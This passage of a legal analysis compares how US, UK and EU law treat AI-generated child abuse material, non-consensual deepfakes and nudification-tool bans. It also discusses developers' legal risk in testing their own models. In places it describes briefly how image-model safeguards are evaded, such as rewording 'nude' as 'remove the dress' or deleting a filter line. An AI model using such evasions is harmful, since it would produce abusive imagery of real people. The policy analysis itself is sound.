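A European defendant could also argue that a chatbot's output is like a newspaper column. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. But the newspaper printed the same words for everyone, whereas a chatbot composes its reply from what the user has told it, and its memory and its response to signs of danger are functions of the software. The comparison is therefore more convincing when a chatbot gets a single fact wrong than when it fails to react to what the user has told it. The bus driver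 in Utrecht would do better to base his claim on the lost diagnosis than on the advice about salt.

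## Illegal artifacts: material that is unlawful to make, hold or share

Unlike the families suing OpenAI, who have to prove an injury, a prosecutor with an illegal artifact can start with the file itself as evidence. This is simplest with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is harder, because an intimate picture of an adult is unlawful only if the adult did not consent, and the picture doesn't show whether they did.

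Many illegal artifacts also have victims. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that more than a dozen parents and their daughters have sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies. They allege that the school did nothing while male students generated hundreds of sexually explicit deepfakes of at least 59 girls. Explicit pictures of real children are contraband even if the children never learn of them, but the girls' claim depends on how the pictures harmed them and what the school knew. The complaint does not name the AI companies, perhaps because a finished picture rarely shows which software made it.

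### Who makes a file that a model generates

Criminal statutes distinguish between making, possessing, distributing and hosting illegal material. When a model generates the file, who performs each act depends largely on whose computer runs it.

According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors say Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and wrote prompts that produced hundreds of sexual images of young children. He then allegedly sent such images to a minor on Instagram. If these allegations are true, he made, possessed and distributed the material himself. Instagram's owner, Meta, carried the message and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. The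 model's developer did not make, possess, distribute or carry the images, so any complaint against it would be about an enabling capability.

In the Ghent case, the former partner only typed a sentence and uploaded a portrait. The retouching shop's server ran the model, stored the file for as long as its software kept customers' files, and sent it to him, so the shop physically made, held and delivered the picture. But nobody at the shop knew the picture existed. Criminal law would normally attribute the making to the customer, just as it blames the sender of a parcel bomb and not the unsuspecting courier. If the picture had shown a child and an employee had later found and kept it, the shop could be guilty of possession.

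English courts have blurred the distinction between making and holding illegal material. Since *R v Bowden* (2000), a person who downloads an indecent photograph of a child has "made" one, because the download creates a new copy. A person convicted in England of making CSAM may therefore have downloaded it rather than generated it.

Hosting illegal material usually becomes an offence only once the host knows about it. American platforms must report apparent CSAM when they learn of it, but federal law does not require them to search for it.

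### The Take It Down Act

The main American federal law on NCII, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, covers distribution and hosting. Its criminal provisions prohibit "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. A synthetic image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor.

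If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or did cause it. The offence is therefore defined partly by the object and partly by the injury. It does not cover making or possessing the material. If the former partner had lived in Ohio, he would have committed a crime under the Act only by posting the picture, not by ordering it, although some states have stricter laws.

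The first person convicted under the Act was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models, according to Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement*. If that number is right, a refusal by any one provider would hardly have slowed him. That is a good reason to prosecute the user, but it also suggests that weak safeguards were common.

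The second part of the Act requires platforms to remove the images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. According to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), a platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. A violation can cost $53,088. *Reminder*, from the adult industry's trade body, the Free Speech Coalition, lists what the request needs: a signature, contact information, enough detail to identify the image, and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent to publication. The victim does not have to prove harm or identify who made the image.

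The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and some that regularly publish NCII. It includes nonprofits but not broadband or email providers, as the law firm Wiley notes in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Under the Act, the social network in the Ghent case would have missed the deadline by a week. The retouching shop probably would not have had to remove anything, because it returns pictures privately to its customers.

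The duty has two weaknesses. A cropped or mirrored copy is arguably not identical, so a persistent harasser can force the victim to file one request after another. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, while those that wrongly keep a picture up risk a penalty. A cautious platform will therefore delete when in doubt, including when someone files a dishonest request against a lawful picture.

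The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, Newsroom America reported. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the removal deadline. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on victims who know the law and track the deadline.

### British and European rules

England and Wales punish acts that come before sharing, as well as sharing itself. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, has been a specific offence there since January 2024. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody does. If the former partner had made his request in Leeds, he would have broken the law before the shop's server did anything.

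The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a duty on platforms to remove intimate images, according to Tang's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). The Act's intimate-image reforms were not yet in force in July, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

The EU sets a lower minimum, which member states may exceed. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives them until June 2027 to criminalise publishing intimate images without consent where serious harm is likely. For manipulated pictures, the required offence covers only people who both make the picture and then make it accessible to the public. It also covers only fakes that appear to show "sexually explicit activities", so a state could arguably comply without criminalising a fake of someone standing naked.

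CSAM is the exception to this focus on publication because it is the only kind of content whose mere creation EU law criminalises, according to Panattoni (2025) in *Generative AI and criminal law*. The relevant 2011 directive covers realistic images of children who do not exist. But member states may exempt a person who makes such images and keeps them solely for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and no CSAM showing a real person was used to make them.

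British law has no such exemption for photorealistic images. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies 13 the year before.

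### Images of children who do not exist

American law on CSAM developed around harm to real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of CSAM even when it was not obscene, because producing it involves abusing a child and its circulation prolongs the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also let states ban possession at home, to shrink the market. Both rulings depended on there being real victims, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated pictures that merely appeared to show minors.

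Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision limits the ban on computer-generated images to those "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor. Another bans obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, even if the minor does not exist. Material is obscene, roughly, if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. The First Amendment does not protect the sale of obscene material, but under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the government cannot punish someone merely for possessing it at home.

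Prosecutors used the obscenity provision against Anderegg. The Justice Department announced his arrest in 2024 in *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, which stated that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". But the government conceded that none of the charged images depicted a real child, and the trial judge dismissed the possession charge. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in August 2026.

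LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full reasoning. The government argued that offenders can use synthetic images to groom children, that the images normalise abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that investigators struggle to tell synthetic images from real ones. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. That ruling left room for a ban if the government could show a much more direct connection between virtual images and abuse, but the government brought no new evidence of one. The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

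Better technology has strengthened the argument about telling real images from synthetic ones more than it has the other arguments. In 2002, Justice Clarence Thomas warned that the government might one day be unable to prove that any picture showed a real child. Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately that some experts believe that day may have arrived, and they asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

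In practice, the ruling protects very little. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of transferring them to a minor. Someone who generates a picture at home has also produced it, and someone who downloads one has received it. The statute makes both acts crimes. In Arkansas, a jury convicted a man of receiving obscene depictions of minors after officers found three anime images on his computer, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the statute can apply to a hand-drawn cartoon.

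These cases mean that harm-first allocation cannot separate illegal artifacts from harm to persons to the same degree in every country. Britain bans the material itself, while the United States bans CSAM mainly because of the harm to the child. When no real child is involved, the United States relies on obscenity law, which is weakest against material kept at home.

A real child may still be involved through the training data. The two concurring judges in *Anderegg* noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for synthetic images creates demand for real ones to train on, the reasoning in *Osborne* could apply again. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* raises a similar objection, that models learn from existing images. Training on real abuse images could also defeat the EU's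 private-use exemption. The training-data argument seems weak for a general model trained on billions of pictures, because a few hundred abuse images may have contributed almost nothing to a given output. It is much stronger for a model that an offender has fine-tuned on such images.

### Testing for material that nobody may make

Before releasing an image model, a careful developer would want to know whether it can produce CSAM. The obvious test is to prompt the model for it, but if the model complies, the developer has made CSAM and now possesses it. A government memorandum to the UK Parliament stated that companies were legally blocked from running such tests, or faced significant legal risk if they did, and so could not find out when their safeguards failed.

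Developers can test indirectly by checking whether a model generates both nude adults and clothed children, and assuming that if it does, it can combine the two. They can also remove sexual images from the training data, or check that a filter blocks a forbidden prompt before the model runs. But none of these methods shows how the model responds when somebody gets past the filter.

Britain has chosen to authorise some testing. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduced a defence covering tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). During the House of Lords debate, the government explained that testers could otherwise be prosecuted for the images they produced (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The defence is now part of the 2026 Act, but a minister decides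 by regulation who may test and on what conditions. It does not protect a small developer that tests without authorisation.

US federal law has a defence for people who possess fewer than three CSAM images and promptly destroy or report them. It might help someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a tester who runs thousands of prompts, and it does not cover production. The EU's 2011 directive lets member states allow conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, so a developer's legal position may differ by country.

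The developer is often best placed to stop a model from producing illegal material, but a strict ban on making such material discourages the developer from testing whether the model can produce it. Lawmakers who sort harms first would still need to notice when a rule written for one kind of harm can obstruct a duty that belongs to another. A narrow licence for testers seems better than a general exemption for AI companies, because it lets the authorities control who handles the material and require its destruction.

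### Whether a model can be an illegal artifact

A model's weights are also a file, and the law could ban them because of what the model is for or because of what the weights contain.

Britain has taken the first approach. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything, including a program, electronic information or a service, that is "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. People charged with possession or supply have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. Website operators that host such a model for a user are not liable if they did not know what the file was and remove it promptly on finding out. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026.

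According to the government's factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images, not general AI developers. A prosecutor would not need to show that the model had produced any images. The Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. A general model that can be misused this way falls under enabling capability. Bans on nudification tools raise a similar question about purpose.

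The second approach would treat the weights as a copy of the forbidden material. Two copyright rulings from November 2025 show how courts might analyse this, although neither concerned CSAM. In one, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not texts, and that users were responsible for the outputs. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction even though they existed only as numerical values. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had chosen the training data and trained the models.

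A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The photo agency Getty had dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by making Stable Diffusion available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a set of weights could be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of a work, or have contained one at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

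The rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, the songwriters could show that the model reproduced their lyrics nearly intact. Getty argued only that making the model in Britain would have infringed its copyright, not that the weights stored its photographs. The judges also applied different statutes. One can accept both results by asking whether a particular model has memorised a particular work. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to take the question of the weights to the Court of Appeal.

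If the Munich reasoning applied to CSAM, a model that could reproduce an abuse photograph from its training data would contain that photograph. Some legal definitions could support this reading. Britain's 1978 law on indecent photographs of children covers electronically stored data "capable of conversion" into a photograph, and US federal law has similar wording for images. The British government evidently did not want to rely on this reading, since its factsheet describes even models fine-tuned for CSAM as legal until the new offence applies.

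If weights counted as CSAM whenever they had memorised one illegal picture, everyone who had downloaded the model would hold contraband, and most would have no way to find out. The requirement of knowledge would protect them at first, but if a researcher published proof of the memorisation, thousands of people could suddenly be at risk of prosecution. A ban based on a model's purpose avoids this problem, because someone who seeks out a model built to depict abused children can be expected to know what it does.

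### Who is culpable in criminal law

Panattoni divides cases by intent. Someone who uses a generator to commit a crime, or designs one for that purpose, is directly responsible, and the involvement of AI changes little. Police have arrested people for making CSAM with the chatbot Grok, according to Techdirt, while the lawsuits against its maker, xAI, are a separate matter.

The harder cases involve companies that lawfully supplied a tool to a criminal and might be prosecuted as accomplices. Panattoni argues that making the technical means available is not enough for blame. Whether recklessness should suffice is controversial, and she would exclude negligence. On her view, the Ghent app provider would not be an accomplice just for failing to test its editor, though it might still owe compensation or a regulatory fine.

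A company can be prosecuted for failing to prevent a crime only if it had a legal duty to act. Writing before the EU's 2026 amendment, Panattoni found no such duty for generative AI in EU or US law. The amendment's rule on safeguards comes closer to creating one, but the AI Act punishes companies with administrative fines, not prison. Even if a duty existed, the prosecutor would have to show that fulfilling it would have prevented the crime. Panattoni thinks this is difficult when many people contribute to an output, and she adds that a company can monitor a chatbot it runs itself but not a model that people have downloaded.

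Some scholars she cites would instead criminalise the intentional or reckless failure to take prescribed safety measures, so that prosecutors would not have to link the failure to a particular picture. She worries that fear of severe punishment would discourage investment, and that the standard of care for generative AI is still unsettled. Britain's image-generator offence avoids the need for a settled standard by punishing the supply of a specialised tool. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to or connived in it are guilty too.

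## Tools open to one illegal use: the nudification bans

A nudification tool is software that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Until recently, the law mostly punished people for what they did with the pictures rather than restricting the software. In 2026 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the US state of Minnesota each banned supplying these tools. Their laws differ most in how they treat a company that never wanted its customers to make such images with its software.

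### From the picture to the tool

Banning individual pictures has limits because somebody has to find each picture and then the person who ordered it, usually after other people have seen it. One app can make fake nudes of thousands of people, so shutting it down may prevent more harm than convicting one of its customers. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, supported an EU ban partly because existing rules, such as the Digital Services Act for online platforms, mainly address how the pictures spread. Both work for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group in Berlin.

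Lawmakers took the same step against counterfeit money long ago. Many countries punish people for making plates for printing banknotes, even if no false note has been spent, because the plates have hardly any honest use. A dedicated nudification app resembles the plates, while a general image editor is more like a colour photocopier, which people buy for other reasons even though it can copy banknotes. Many photocopiers have features that block the copying of banknotes, and lawmakers increasingly expect something similar in image editors.

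These bans combine two of the four kinds of harm, illegal artifacts and enabling capability. As with contraband, the authorities can act before anyone has been hurt. But the software is objectionable only because of what it helps someone else do, so it also matters whether the supplier could foresee the misuse and tried to prevent it. Which category a court applies makes little difference for a dedicated app, but it matters a great deal for a general editor, because a careful company has a defence if the editor is treated as a capability but not if it is treated as contraband. Minnesota's law is closer to the contraband model, and the EU's to the capability model.

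### What the EU ban covers

The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The EU added it as points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Both points restrict placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover the making of that material, so a woman who once posed nude for a photographer has not thereby agreed to a synthetic picture.

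According to the regulation's preamble, the depiction of the person has to be realistic, but the scene does not. The ban therefore covers a lifelike nude of a real politician riding a dragon. It does not cover a cartoon of the same politician or a lifelike nude of someone who does not exist. It also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so software that only swaps a woman's clothes for a modest bikini seems to fall outside the ban, even if she objects.

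Article 5(1b) adds an exception for edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The preamble's examples include changing the background and raising the contrast. So someone who sharpens a leaked nude photograph has not used a banned tool, though sharing the result may be a crime.

Point (bb) covers systems that generate CSAM, unless national law provides a defence for people who had a legal right to act as they did. The preamble mentions police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. The exception only partly solves the problem that developers may break the law by testing their own safeguards. A tester with a defence under national law does not breach the AI Act, but the regulation does not create that defence.

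### When a provider or deployer breaks the EU ban

On their own, points (ba) and (bb) would ban almost every capable image generator. Article 5(1a) narrows them by giving two grounds on which a provider can be liable.

One ground is that the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that advertises its app as a way to undress classmates therefore cannot avoid the ban by forbidding that use in its terms of service.

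The other ground does not depend on the provider's intent. The authority must show that the system's design, training or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". It must also show that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that comes to light. The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider whose system produced the material once in a way that nobody could repeat.

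The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is less strict than the article's phrase, "reliably prevent". A provider whose filters stop 99.9 per cent of attempts would have a stronger case under the preamble, but the article prevails where the two conflict.

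The preamble also says that providers may continue to develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images. The EU has therefore banned supplying this ability without safeguards, rather than the ability itself.

The narrower test for deployers depends on their purpose. It covers a deployer who bypasses a lawful system's safeguards to make the forbidden material, but not one who produces such an image by accident or uses a badly protected system for lawful work. The test is harder to apply to a deployer that learns what its customers are doing and carries on. If the Ghent retouching shop noticed that a third of its orders were for nudes of clothed women and kept accepting them, it would still have no particular wish to make such pictures. A regulator would probably infer the purpose from the business, but the text does not expressly make knowledge sufficient.

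### Three systems under the EU test

The first case is a website that offers to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services where customers register with an email address, get the first few pictures free and need no permission from the person shown. Such a site's purpose is enough to bring it under the ban. Adding a box for customers to tick to confirm they have consent would not help much, because under the preamble a system built for intimate images should collect consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. A service that checked adult performers' identities before letting them make images of themselves could remain lawful.

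If a ban covers a general image editor with weak filters at all, it does so on the safeguards ground. Suppose the editor rejects the word "nude" but accepts a request to "remove the dress", and testers get a nude from 40 of 100 clothed portraits. The result is foreseeable and reproducible, and nobody has to alter the software. The provider would have to defend its filters, which would be difficult if competitors also check the finished picture before delivering it. Its position would be much better if the editor did check finished pictures, users got through only once in 50,000 attempts, and the provider fixed reported weaknesses. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for sexual pictures of a person but that users can evade these blocks. A successful evasion therefore does not prove a breach, though it might if the trick had been known for months and still worked.

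The last example is an image model whose developer removed nudity from the training data before publishing the weights. If someone must collect thousands of explicit pictures and fine-tune the model for several days before it can undress anyone, that is surely a significant technical modification, and the original developer should not be liable. The ban may not even apply to the developer, since it covers AI systems and weights alone may not count as one. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the modified system as a new development. This responds to a warning from AlgorithmWatch that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the largest companies.

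It is less clear what counts as significant. Some image generators come with a separate safety filter that a user can switch off by deleting a line of code, which takes little effort but changes the system's behaviour a great deal. Add-ons create a similar problem, because the maker may have worked on one for weeks while the person who downloads it needs only a minute. The most sensible test seems to be how much work an ordinary user has to do. A developer would then get little credit for a filter anyone can delete, and more for cleaning its training data. But if other people's add-ons count, a careful developer's legal position could worsen because of something a stranger uploaded. The preamble makes some allowance for this, since the corrections it calls for after misuse depend on how the provider released the system.

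### Fines, regulators and draft guidelines

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher of the two applies to most companies and the lower to small and medium-sized enterprises. Companies just above that size, which EU law calls small mid-caps, get the lower amount for some other breaches of the Act but not this one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €700 million, and a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million up to €35 million. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000.

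Companies for which nudification is an unwanted by-product therefore face the heaviest fines, while a small business that makes its money from nudification might treat €140,000 as an operating cost. An order to take the service off the market would hurt that business more, if the authorities can find the operator. Köver questions how effective a rule can be when providers can keep trading in obscure parts of the internet.

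National authorities enforce the ban, except in the cases reserved for the Commission's AI Office. In Germany, this is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. Under the regulation, victims also keep any remedies they have under national law, even if the state collects a fine.

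On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines on interpreting it and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies must therefore comply for at least five weeks before they have final guidance on questions such as how much modification is significant, and even that guidance will not bind the courts.

### Minnesota's strict liability

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, passed almost unanimously in spring 2026 and was due to take effect on 1 August. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to nudify an image.

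According to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows nudification. Victims can also sue for damages, which is a more direct route to compensation than the EU's fines.

Kosseff, a law professor, calls this strict liability because the company's state of mind does not matter. Suppose users try 200,000 times to make a general image generator undress somebody, and its filters stop 99.9% of the attempts, so 200 succeed. The provider could argue in the EU that its safeguards were adequate, but in Minnesota those 200 successes could cost it up to $100 million, at a maximum of $500,000 each. A judge might impose far less, but the company could not be sure of that when deciding whether to offer the product.

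The law exempts tools that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill in directing and controlling the output (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Act Summary Chapter 72*). Traditional photo-editing software should qualify, because making a convincing fake by hand takes talent and time. Model weights that only an experienced programmer can adapt might qualify too. The exemption resembles the EU's phrase about significant technical modification, since both laws treat ease of use as the main danger. But it does not cover a general-purpose generator that is easy to use, even one with strong safeguards.

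A court could narrow the law by ruling that a company with strong filters does not "allow" what a user does by defeating them. In ordinary English, someone who locks the door has not allowed a burglar to enter. On that reading, Minnesota's rule would come close to the EU's. But federal judges have limited room to reinterpret a state's statute, and Minnesota's courts would have the final say on what it means.

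### xAI's challenge and the dispute over state of mind

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Minnesota in the last days of July. MPR News (2026) reported its argument that the law violates the First Amendment. The company also objects to the definition of "intimate part", which it considers so broad that it covers parts of the body people routinely show in public, according to the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, replied that there were worthy debates to have about AI policy but that "this is not one of them".

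In September 2026 the federal district court refused to block the law. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted an injunction against it. In early November Kosseff wrote that the appeal might settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

Opponents of strict liability can draw on a line of Supreme Court cases about other kinds of speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. A bookseller facing such a rule would sell only the books he had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. The Court later held that states may not impose liability for defamation without some fault, and in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) it required at least recklessness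 to punish someone for making threats. An image company facing $500,000 for each failure would also restrict lawful material. It might refuse to draw any real person in swimwear, reject medical illustrations and political satire, or stop serving Minnesota.

The state's supporters can reply that the bookseller is a poor comparison. He sold books other people had written and could not read them all, whereas an image generator makes the picture itself, and its owner can have software check every picture before delivery. The law concerns what a product does, and American law often holds sellers liable for harm from dangerous products without proof of carelessness. If liability depended on knowledge, companies would have a reason not to check what their products make. The exemption for skilled creators also leaves artists and satirists other means of expression. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606*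 (2026) supported the bill, although the American Civil Liberties Union often opposes restrictions on speech.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a criminal law against sharing intimate images without consent, even under the most demanding constitutional test. The state's interest in protecting victims is therefore well established. But the ruling also helps opponents of HF 1606, because the law it upheld applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and who knew or should have known that the person shown had not consented. HF 1606 has no comparable condition for companies.

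The objection to strict liability is persuasive when the company is careful and its product has many lawful uses, but weak when the company sells a dedicated nudification app, because it plainly knows what the app is for. Minnesota could therefore add a defence for reasonable safeguards and still deter the worst offenders almost as well. The law would lose some deterrence against large companies with mediocre filters, and juries would have to judge technical evidence about which safeguards are reasonable. Supporters of strict liability want to avoid such trials, in which a well-funded defendant can usually find an expert to say that its filters were normal for the industry.

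### The British tool offence

Supplying nudification tools is a crime in England and Wales under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, before the Act's duty on platforms to remove intimate images. The section applies to anyone who builds, modifies, provides or offers something for use as a "generator of purported intimate images", which can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with five for the separate offence concerning generators of child sexual abuse images. The section does not cover merely possessing a nudification tool.

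The prosecutor has to prove only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant was making or supplying the software for that use, and does not have to prove what the defendant was thinking. The advertising, price list and sample pictures would be relevant. The defendant has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without the consent of the person shown. Consent appears only in this defence, so even a company that serves only consenting adults has to prove that its checks were good enough.

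This approach leaves a gap for general tools. A reasonable person would be unlikely to conclude that a company sells a photo editor for undressing people just because its filters are poor, but would be more likely to if the company knew that most customers used it that way. The EU's safeguards test covers a negligent provider more clearly, but Britain can threaten individuals with prison. Complicit directors and managers are also guilty, and a sentence of at least 12 months makes them registered sex offenders. The offence also covers British companies that act abroad. The Home Office gave police guidance on it in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

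The likely results under the three laws are as follows, assuming that Minnesota's takes effect as written.

| System | EU | Minnesota | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudification app | Banned because of its purpose | Liable for each use | Criminal offence |
| General editor with weak filters | Banned if the result is foreseeable and reproducible | Liable for each use | Probably no offence without more evidence of its use |
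| General editor with strong filters that a user defeats | Probably lawful if the provider corrects known weaknesses | Liable, unless "allow" implies some failure of care | Probably no offence |
| Weights that need substantial modification | Developer probably not liable; whoever supplies the modified system may be | Probably exempt if the work requires real skill | Developer probably not guilty; the adapter may be |

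### App stores, model hosts and payment firms

Most customers find a nudification tool through a search engine or an advertisement, download it from an app store and pay by card. Each of these intermediaries can cut off many tools at once, but none of the three laws is aimed mainly at them.

On the day the AI Act ban began to apply, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to send questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law, but it puts the burden on a few large companies that the Commission can easily find, unlike many operators of nudification apps.

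Britain exempts unwitting hosts of nudification tools on the same terms as hosts of CSA image-generators, but an app store has weaker grounds for claiming ignorance than most hosts. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, so a prosecutor could argue that they knew what an app did from the start, at least where its name or screenshots made that clear. In the United States, Section 230 would probably give an app store a strong defence against claims over somebody else's app. Minnesota's law is also ambiguous about stores, because a store controls its listings but does not own or control each app in the way its developer does.

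Sites that host model weights face a harder sorting task. An uploader may advertise that a file can undress celebrities, or may mention only that it improves skin texture. The host can easily remove files advertised for misuse, but to discover unadvertised misuse it would have to run the model and take on the legal risks of testing. A duty to act on specific knowledge suits such hosts better than a duty to inspect every upload.

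Payment firms have considerable power over these sites, though none of the three laws gives them a specific duty. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models that imitate real people, partly under pressure from payment companies. A card company cannot see the pictures, but it can identify a merchant that sells nudification and refuse to process its payments. If the company keeps processing them after a regulator's warning, a claim of secondary liability becomes more plausible. Governments have reason to be cautious about relying on this power, because payment firms can also cut off lawful businesses without a hearing. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search results after pressure from its payment processors, and many of the developers had broken no law.

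## General-purpose capability that helps others do harm

Nearly everyone who uses the capabilities that worry governments uses most of them lawfully. Nudification apps are an exception because they have one obvious use, and several legislatures have banned them. Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to find weak passwords, and she asks a chatbot for a program that tries thousands of passwords on the hospital's login page. An hour later, an extortionist asks for the same program in the same words. The chatbot's ability to write the program is an enabling capability, and at this stage it has not hurt anyone.

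If the extortionist then locks the hospital's records and a patient dies, the death is a harm to a person, and the family can sue over it. The capability remains a separate problem because other extortionists can still ask for the program. A ban like the ones on nudification apps would solve this problem, but it would also take the program away from the tester.

### Why duties come before the injury

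The other three kinds of harm usually leave something a court can examine, such as an injury, a file or a loss of income. A dangerous capability gives nobody a legal claim until someone misuses it, and by then compensation may be inadequate or impossible.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when the defendant could not pay for all the harm or would probably not be sued. Suppose a developer with assets of $300 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $300 million, so its expected loss is $3 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would not spend $5 million a year on safeguards that removed the risk.

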